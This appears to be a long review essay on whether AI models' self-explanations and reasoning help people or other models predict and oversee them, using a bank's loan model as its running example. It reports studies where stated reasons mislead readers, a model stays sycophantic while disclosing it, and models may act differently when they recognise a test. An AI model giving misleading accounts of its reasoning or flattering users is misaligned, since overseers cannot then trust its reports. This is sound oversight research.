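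GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did well at this when it summarised news articles. Its new summaries contained 81% or 89% of the elements, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the original summary. When it gave medical advice, the figures were only 51% and 59%. The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of new questions.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, than on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as answering medical questions. A small change to a medical question can call for quite different advice. For example, if someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice may change from warming up properly to stopping the supplement.

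This may be right, but the two tasks also differed in ways that favoured the summaries. For summarising, the model was told to keep its explanations abstract and avoid any details of the article, while for medical advice it was told to identify the important details. Almost any decent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could predict its inclusion without an explanation. The medical explanations were also harder to score, because GPT-4 Turbo split them into elements correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for the summaries.

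In one of the study's checks, the researchers put the original explanation into the prompt for the new input, and every element of it appeared in the output. The model could follow its explanation when given the text, which it normally doesn't see when it handles a new input. A bank that likes its model's stated criteria could therefore put them in the instructions for every file and check whether the model follows them.

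### A small rise in accuracy and a large rise in confidence

Hong and Roth ran the most useful experiment for judging whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, because they measured predictions with and without explanations. Their 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The researchers took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, then altered each one in seven ways. In each of two rounds, participants predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, rated their confidence and wrote a short reason for each prediction. They saw GPT-4's explanations only in the second round.

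The rise in accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be:

√[(0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) ÷ 700] ≈ 0.026

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, so the measured gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

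This calculation is slightly less precise than it could be, because the same people answered in both rounds and it doesn't compare their paired answers. In a paired comparison, a net gain of 14 would be statistically significant if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions changed between rounds, for example if 32 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. It wouldn't be significant if 100 changed. Hong and Roth don't report how many did. Even a significant gain might have come from practice, since no group answered twice without explanations.

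Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21, a little above "moderately confident" on the labels they saw, to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if each of the 28 people had given only one rating per round, and the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows, the rise would be about 2.5 times its standard error. Seeing the question a second time may have contributed, but participants clearly became much more confident without becoming much more accurate.

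Hong and Roth present the rise in confidence as a benefit. It would be one if people had been too unsure in the first round, or if their confidence had risen mainly on the predictions they got right. The averages can't show whether confidence rose mainly on those predictions. This matters because a supervisor is less likely to check a file if a printed reason has made her surer of a wrong prediction about it.

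The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions:

| Alteration | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced by a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Underlying assumption changed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Quantity word or similar changed | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
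| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |

Each row has only 100 predictions per round and a margin of error of at least 10 points either way, so the order of the rows means little. When the rows are pooled, accuracy rose by 4 points on the first four kinds of question and didn't rise on the three kinds in which a language model wrote a new question. The 4-point rise is within the margin of error.

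The accuracy levels are more informative than the changes. When the researchers changed an assumption, people predicted the answer correctly only 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. In one of these questions, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley. The altered question asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's original explanation included size and weight among its reasons, which suggests that it would now answer yes. But the other reasons were that Oscars are awards and that bowling would damage them, which suggests no. The explanation didn't indicate which reasons mattered, so a reader couldn't tell how GPT-4 would answer when one was removed.

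The bottom three rows also make the 81% to 84% precision in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* look less impressive. That study and Hong and Roth's used questions from the same collection and tested explanations from GPT-4. In the earlier study, language models wrote follow-up questions to suit each explanation, and a question didn't count if the explanation implied no answer to it. Hong and Roth's language models wrote their questions without seeing the explanations, and participants had to answer every one. Their accuracy with explanations was between 47% and 58%. A supervisor's situation is closer to the one in Hong and Roth's study, since the next applicant isn't chosen to suit the last explanation she read.

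Participants' written reasons show that the model's explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One participant read that a national programme gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and concluded that, according to the model, few students were guaranteed a school lunch. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered. One explanation about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 depended on "if all conditions align", and the participant couldn't predict the model's answer once the conditions had changed.

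In other cases the explanation was misleading. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each outcome occurred.

### Can people follow the reasoning itself?

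Models that reason at length before answering give readers much more text to use. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in this text affect later ones. They used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school maths problems. To test for an effect, they deleted one sentence, kept everything else before a later sentence, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had affected it. They turned off the models' randomness so that only the deletion could cause a change.

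Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question marked four sentences, and participants had to choose the only one that affected a particular later sentence. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without the correct one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. People with a technical education or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question.

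Agreement between participants wasn't a good sign that they were right either. At least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of those 25. Participants did worse than chance on Qwen3's reasoning (21%) but better on DeepSeek-R1's (38%). The models may really differ, but with so few questions for each, the gap may instead depend on which sentences the researchers happened to use.

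One question shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. Partway through its reasoning, it writes that each sprint is 60 metres. If the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" is deleted, the model starts planning what to find first instead. A reader would naturally trace the step to a different sentence, which gives the same distance, but deleting that one makes no difference, presumably because the distance is also in the original problem.

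The experiment shows that people are bad at identifying what made a model write a particular sentence next. It doesn't show whether they can predict the model's answers, because both models solved every problem and anyone who could do the sums would have predicted all the final answers. Deleting a sentence can also change the order in which a model says things without changing its conclusion, and deleting one sentence at a time misses the influence of facts that the text repeats.

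The result is still a warning for anyone who oversees a model by reading its reasoning. Suppose the loan model writes two pages about an applicant, including one sentence about a missed payment and another about the postcode. The supervisor might feel sure that the missed payment led to the rejection because that explanation seems sensible. Levy and colleagues give her good reason to be less sure, even if her coworkers agree with her.

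### Useful criteria or false confidence?

The best argument for self-explanations is that they can state a rule the model uses. "I reject anyone with a missed payment in the past year unless they earn over 60,000" would let a person predict the model's decisions on hundreds of applicants if it were true. Participants in Hong and Roth's study seemed to benefit when they had a criterion like this to apply. Self-explanations also seem to contain more useful information than people get from them, since both Hong and Roth and Mayne and colleagues found larger gains when language models made the predictions than when people did.

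The argument against a model's own explanations is that a good one leads people to trust the model, whether or not they have learned anything about it. Several experiments on trust support this, although they asked people to judge the AI's answers or make decisions with its help, not to predict its behaviour. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning contained errors.

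Palod and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and maths problems. Seeing the model's full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. This result is slightly more favourable to the reasoning than the researchers' description of it as persuasive regardless of correctness. But the reasoning didn't help people catch errors, which matters most for oversight. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted fewer wrong answers (47%), though with only 25 people in each group this difference could be noise.

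Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 57% of the full reasoning texts and 83% of the one-sided arguments in favour of the answer. A different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered.

The evidence that explanations give human predictors false confidence is currently stronger than the evidence that they give them useful criteria. It isn't conclusive, because only one small study of GPT-4 directly compared confidence with accuracy, and none of these experiments used a model released in 2026. A larger study might find that explanations improve accuracy by a few points.

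Until then, the supervisor can treat a self-explanation as a claim to test. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend reading self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. If the stated reason for rejecting file 201 is the missed payment, she can delete the missed payment, predict the new decision and run the file again. She can then restore it, change the postcode and repeat the test. These two runs could quickly show that the stated reason is wrong, but they won't prove what caused the rejection. She should repeat them if the model's decisions vary.

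## Can a language model take the human predictor's place?

With 700 predictions in each round, Hong and Roth couldn't tell whether a 2-point gain was real. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors and collected over 400,000 predictions, with and without explanations. Most recent research on self-explanations also uses language models in place of people, because studies with people are slow and expensive.

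A machine predictor can show that an explanation contains information that helps predict a model, but not that a person would find and use that information. The few direct comparisons suggest that machine scores are a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people.

### Screening explanations before a human study

In 2022, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, proposed SimEvals, an efficient way to decide which explanations were worth testing on people. For each kind of explanation, they trained a machine-learning model on the information a participant would see, such as a person's record and its LIME weights, together with the right answers. The trained model's accuracy on new cases measured how much the explanation revealed.

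Chen and colleagues found that when one explanation scored far above another with their method, people also did much better with it. They warned against relying on small differences, and they meant the method to guide human studies, not replace them. A trained predictor can find patterns that people miss. In the photograph experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for example, a small network learned from heat maps that hadn't helped the human participants.

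*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the predictor instead of training one. Its questions cover twelve topics related to safety, including hiring, sycophancy and power-seeking. They have no factual answer, so a predictor can't score well just by knowing the subject. For each question, GPT-4 saw ten similar ones with the target model's probability of answering yes to each and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. It then estimated the probability for the new question without seeing an explanation of the new answer, since that could have revealed the answer.

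If the target model says yes with probability *y* and the predictor estimates *p*, the score is:

divergence = *y* ln(*y* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

This is the predictor's expected logarithmic score minus the best possible expected score, so a perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate of 60% when the true figure is 80% scores 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation, including the models' own reasoning and lists of influential words, but none consistently helped, and the averages stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

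GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When the researchers replaced the target model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 a rough description of how the formula weighted each part of a question, the score improved from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better). Giving it the exact weights improved the score to 0.16. The real explanations therefore probably failed more because of problems with the explanations than because of the predictor.

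### Eighteen target models and five predictors

Mayne and colleagues got a much more favourable result with newer models. They turned records from public datasets into short descriptions, each with a question that had two possible answers. For example, one record gives an employee's age, pay, commute and time at the company, and the question is whether she will leave soon. The target model answers and explains its answer. The predictor is given the question, the target's answer and a similar record, then predicts the target's answer for that record, once without the explanation and once with it.

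The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six covered subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas. Explanations made predictions more accurate on average for all 18 target models. Predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time without explanations and 70% to 82% with them. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the predictors' errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37%.

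| Family of target models | NSG, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% |
| GPT-5 | 33%, 34%, 35% |
| Claude 4.5 | 27%, 34%, 28% |
| Gemini 3 | 31%, 28% |

Size seems to help only among the smallest models. The Qwen models improved at every step from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters had the highest score, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size stops mattering above a modest level of ability. This may be part of the reason explanations failed in the 2023 test, which used two small models that are now very old.

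Randomness in the target models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. Even allowing for that randomness, the explanations achieved only 46% of the possible gain for the largest Qwen model and 38% for the largest Gemma model. A fully faithful explanation would also mention when the model could have answered either way, but the researchers never saw one that did.

NSG varied widely by subject, at 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from one Gemma model made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30%.

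Depending on the target model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between 6% and 9% for the leading ones. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little too strong. Some of the predictions would have been wrong without the explanation too, and others probably failed because the target model was almost equally likely to give either answer. In the income task, these failures were more common when the records differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age, so there was little sign that prejudice in particular was being left out of the explanations.

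Much of the gain came from correcting the predictors' bias towards expecting the target model's answer to change. When a change to a record made no difference to the answer, predictors without the explanation expected a different answer 17% to 39% of the time. With the explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. If at least half of the changes made no difference, this correction accounts for most of the gain.

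People may not share this bias. Many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that the model would repeat its earlier answer when the new question was similar. An explanation that helps mainly by discouraging predictors from expecting a change would not help them much.

### Does the explanation describe the model or the question?

An explanation can improve predictions without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. It might just set out a sensible way to answer the question, which most capable models would follow. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

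Models' own explanations raised NSG by only 1.7 to 4.3 points more than other models' explanations did. The difference was largest in the GPT-5 family, where NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. In every family, other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

The remaining tenth can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned her pay, age, education and junior position. In the altered record, she had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed about whether she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted the target model's answer when they had its own explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

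*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. The researchers paired 1,204 questions with other questions about the same passages and had GPT-5 mini predict three small models' answers. They compared the models' own explanations with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the passage that most influenced an answer. A template turned each attribution into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

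| Explanation shown to the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8 to 9 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential word | −1 to +1 point |

A single word evidently gave the predictor too little context. Having a language model rewrite the attributions to make them more fluent produced a gain of only about 2 points.

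The large gain from step-by-step reasoning came mostly from what it revealed about the passage. Reasoning by Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24 points when the predictor used it to predict Llama 3, and by 18 points when predicting the other two models. In one case, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included a fact that any careful reader could have supplied, that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the predictor correctly expected the target model to give no answer.

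Mayne and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen models, where short explanations helped more than the full reasoning. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. It also concerned a single record, whereas reasoning about a passage can happen to cover the next question too.

A general account of how to judge a loan application may well help the bank's supervisor predict the loan model's decisions better. She could get most of that benefit by asking another capable model to explain the decision. But both explanations might leave out a peculiarity of the loan model, such as how it treats one postcode.

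### When explanations make little difference

Poché and colleagues found that machine predictors often make nearly the same predictions whether or not they have an explanation. The target models were text classifiers that, for example, sorted biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The explanations described concepts the classifier had learned, weighted individual words or gave reasons in prose. Explanations produced only small gains for three of the four predictors, and the fourth didn't follow even that pattern.

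The quality of an explanation seemed to matter little. For a classifier that had to distinguish dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another showed only that words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" made the classifier less likely to choose "dentist". Average accuracy was 71.2% with either method.

The researchers suspect that predictors take a shortcut by classifying the text themselves and giving the result as their prediction of what the target model will do. Explicitly instructing them to simulate the target model generally made their scores worse. Hiding the class names blocks the shortcut, but it rewards explanations that leak those names, as the dummy explanation described earlier did. Deleting the names from the explanations wouldn't completely solve this, because a synonym could reveal them just as well.

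Poché and colleagues don't claim that the predictors ignored the explanations, which helped most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. This may explain why Mayne and colleagues found larger gains. Their target models answered correctly only about 58% of the time on questions that had a correct answer, so working out that answer was a poor way to predict them, and the explanations could help more.

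*Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of more surprising behaviour. An AI agent looked through a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for anything unexpected. It then edited the prompts and ran the model again to find out which edits mattered. In 26 of 30 attempts at one prompt, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

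Predictors in this test read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some could also use tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder described earlier. The score was how often a predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that changed the behaviour than to one that didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% without tools and the same with each of the three tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79% without tools to 65% with the natural language autoencoder.

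The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included that link in only 0.6% of cases. This is the most direct test so far of whether such tools help predict a language model's behaviour, and the result is discouraging. The result may not apply to every use of the tools, because the researchers studied only behaviour whose cause they could confirm by editing a prompt.

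Five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with the target models' own explanations than with the conversation alone.

Another example from the same research shows how a model's reasoning can mislead. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have expected the move to make no difference.

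These results probably differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the kind of behaviour being explained is different. With a ten-feature record, the behaviour has only a few possible causes, so an explanation can easily name the right one. In a long conversation, the cause could be the name of a variable or the order of a list. The agent also selected for unexpected behaviour, so these cases were harder than average. The positive results are somewhat encouraging for a bank whose loan model reads standard forms, but they're much weaker evidence for a bank whose AI agent works through emails and documents.

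*Would this change your answer?* also found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. The researchers trained two small models on the same 24,000 examples of how edits had affected one of them, and the other learned to predict those effects just as well as the affected model did. This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, because their models had no such training, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that advantage.

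### Training a model to be easier to predict

If a machine predictor can score explanations cheaply, developers can also use the scores to train models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a predictor. The procedure has five steps:

1. Create pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, and the altered question leaves it out. In the other version, a language model writes a related question.
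2. Run the target model on both questions.
3. Show a predictor the original question, with the target model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the altered question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the target model rewrite its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the predictor gets it right.
5. Train the target model to produce the successful reasoning and avoid the unsuccessful kind, then repeat from step 2.

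With planted cues, the training worked very well. Hase and Potts combined two rates, the share of influenced answers that the predictor caught and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly left alone:

score = √(share caught × share correctly left alone)

The reported improvement is 35 points overall, and between 31 and 48 points on each of the four main datasets for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. On one dataset, the predictor caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Asking a model to explain itself more faithfully, without training it, helped much less.

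In one example, the model had to say whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the doughnut her husband was saving. The prompt included the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons that didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It was just as sycophantic as before, but an overseer reading its reasoning would now know to discount the answer.

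The results were much weaker for related questions without planted cues. The predictor's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the rise came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning. The training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The score for those cues rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and ordinary related questions.

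*Would this change your answer?* tested a different kind of training and found a similar limit. The researchers trained two models on tens of thousands of reports about what had caused their behaviour, including the experiments that supported each conclusion. The models learned to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Weak predictors still did better with these explanations, but strong predictors did worse because they could already work out more from the conversation.

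Training seems to work best when researchers know in advance which influence they want the model to report. A bank could train its loan model to report when a branch manager's note changed a decision, but it couldn't rely on that training to reveal an influence nobody had thought of.

A model trained this way might also learn to write for the machine that scores it rather than for people. The reasoning in the doughnut example would be just as clear to a person, and the rewriting hardly changed the reasoning's average length. But the 35-point improvement was in a machine's accuracy, so it shouldn't be read as an improvement in human prediction.

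### What does a machine's score say about people?

Hong and Roth had people and a language model predict the same answers. The model's predictions matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two predictors guessing at random would agree on half of these yes-or-no questions. People were right about 61% of the time without explanations. If the model was right 70% of the time, it would have agreed with people on about 55% of the questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed agreement of 60% is only slightly higher. Comparing it with how often two people agree would be more informative.

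The gains from explanations differed even more. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 points for a stronger one, but only 2 points for people. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The machine predictors could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so explanations may have led it to answer more often as well as more accurately. The machine figures also average over explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's.

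Testing explanations only on a language model can also miss benefits to people. Mills and colleagues had ten people work for 40 hours each on some of the same predictions as GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate on almost every topic and with almost every kind of explanation. No kind of explanation clearly helped either people or GPT-4 overall. But on questions about hiring, written reasons and lists of influential words helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them.

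To solve this, a researcher could choose a weaker machine predictor, which would have more to learn, but it wouldn't necessarily be more like a person. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained 11 or 12. The difference remains when measured by NSG, which is about 24% for the strong predictors and 34% for the rest. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the weaker model gained the most from explanations, which made it the least like the human participants.

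To check whether a model can replace human predictors, researchers should give it and a group of people the same few hundred cases and see whether the same explanations help both. Similar overall accuracy isn't enough, because the model and the people could be right on different cases. Without this check, machine predictors are most useful for choosing which explanations to test on people. If an explanation greatly improves a machine's accuracy, it contains information that helps with prediction. The lack of a gain is harder to interpret, because the machine may already have the information a person would have learned from the explanation.

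### A machine overseer in its own right

These doubts about human resemblance don't matter if the overseer is a machine. Suppose the bank uses a second model to predict the loan model's decisions and sends any surprising ones to the supervisor. The second model doesn't need to think like her. The bank should test that particular model with the tools and explanations it will have when deployed, and report its accuracy separately for the loan model's correct and incorrect decisions.

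Even a high score on the incorrect decisions could be misleading. Poché and colleagues' predictors anticipated many of the classifier's errors, apparently by making the same errors. A machine overseer like this might correctly predict that the loan model will reject a sound applicant, but fail to flag the rejection as a mistake. The bank should therefore also test whether the second model can identify bad decisions. It could try models from several developers, in case some share fewer of the loan model's mistakes.

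A machine overseer can also run experiments instead of predicting. *Would this change your answer?* didn't let its predictors edit the prompt and rerun the target model, because that would have revealed the answer. In normal use, revealing the answer is the aim. A full investigation of one behaviour in that study cost only $1 to $2. Prediction remains necessary when a trial run could do harm, or when the model might behave differently because it recognises a test.

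For those cases, the bank could train a predictor on the results of earlier experiments. After training on about 37,000 examples, Qwen3-8B predicted how edits would change its own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that had no such training. Another small model could learn this equally well, so the bank could use a separate predictor instead of relying on the loan model's account of itself. The supervisor would still need to know when the predictor was likely to be wrong, so the bank would also have to test how well she could predict its mistakes.

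## Do people who predict a model better also supervise it better?

A prediction test is useful to the bank only if supervisors who score well on it are also better at stopping bad loan decisions. Few experiments have tested anything close to this. People who know where a system goes wrong make better use of it, but people who can predict its output don't reliably notice its mistakes. In one set of experiments, showing people how a simple model worked helped them predict its output but made them less likely to correct a large error.

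### Three skills that can come apart

A supervisor who can predict what a model will decide may not be able to predict when it will be wrong, or notice that a decision is wrong once she sees it. Suppose a loan model gives applicants points for every bank account they hold, and the supervisor has worked this out. When someone who opened eleven accounts last month applies, she correctly predicts that the model will approve the loan, and she misses the mistake because the approval doesn't surprise her. A colleague who has never studied the model couldn't have predicted the approval, but he catches the mistake because he knows that eleven new accounts in a month can be a sign of fraud.

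*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a model's *decision boundary*, which separates inputs that get different outputs, from its *error boundary*, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, anyone who knows both what the model will do and what it should do can work out whether it will err, but the supervisor knew only what it would do.

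### A predictable price that was far too high

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model in the first experiment used two facts about each apartment on Manhattan's Upper West Side:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

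Another version added six more facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, but gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Each of four groups saw one of the two versions, either with its formula or as a "black box" that showed only its prices. The fifth group had no model.

After practising on ten apartments, people with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The first ten of the twelve were ordinary. The eleventh had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the twelfth, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the twelfth at about $1.5 million. People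 without a model gave lower estimates.

As expected, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's prices for ordinary apartments. But they followed those prices no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, although on average they would have done better to copy the model exactly. On the twelfth apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The published statistics imply an average difference of about $37,000, which is small compared with $1.5 million. On the eleventh, which the model overpriced by roughly half a million dollars, seeing a formula had no clear effect on how far people departed from the model's price.

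A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, those who saw a formula corrected the errors about as well as the others. These participants had estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and they saw their earlier estimate while making the final one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. A formula full of numbers may overload people and keep them from noticing the unusual number of bathrooms. People may also stay too close to a number they have already given, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In the first two experiments, that number was their guess at the model's price. People who knew the two-fact formula correctly guessed a high price. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low,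 and this guess pulled their final estimate down, which was the right direction.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-fact model, removed this anchor by not asking anyone to guess the model's price. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less than people who didn't. But the difference was no longer clear when a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. This supports the overload explanation and suggests that a bank should flag unusual files whatever else it shows its supervisors.

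These experiments don't show that predicting a model well makes people worse at catching its errors. In the first two, the people who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting the model, and they belonged to the half that corrected it less. The experiments also compare groups, not individuals, so the best predictors within a group may have been the best at spotting the absurd price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded both measures for every participant with a model in the first two experiments, so someone could check this with their data.

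### What people do when nobody makes them look

Prediction tests force people to pay attention to a model, but ordinary work doesn't. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined this difference in two online experiments with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

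In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the plate's true fat content and the explanation, then said what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would decide correctly, since the fat content told them the correct decision. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 40% with either kind.

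In the decision experiment, 102 different people judged the plates themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| What people did | With photographs | With ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who ran only the prediction test would have seen no difference between the explanations, and might have chosen the one that led people to accept more errors. Asking people which explanation they preferred wouldn't have helped, because most of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

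Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the difference. Nobody can predict the AI's decision without studying the explanation, but people judging a plate can accept the recommendation and skip the explanation, especially if it is tiring to read. Participants in the prediction task did find the ingredient lists more demanding. A small follow-up, in which 11 people made decisions while thinking aloud, fits this account. Most preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction task had, and having to talk may have made them think harder.

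The study compares two kinds of explanation, and different people did the two tasks, so it can't show whether a person who predicts well also decides well. But it gives the bank a reason to be careful with test scores. A supervisor who must predict every decision in a test will study each file, but she may not do that on a busy afternoon when the model has already filled in the answer.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

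There is better evidence that knowing a system's errors helps people supervise it. Bansal and colleagues used the game described earlier, in which accepting good advice earns a player 4 cents and accepting bad advice costs 16 cents. The adviser judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective. It makes errors according to a hidden rule. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle.

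Players learned from their losses, and on average their choices became closer to perfect as the game went on. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour didn't matter. Players earned more when the errors followed a simple rule (red squares) than when they followed a double one (red squares and small circles), and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

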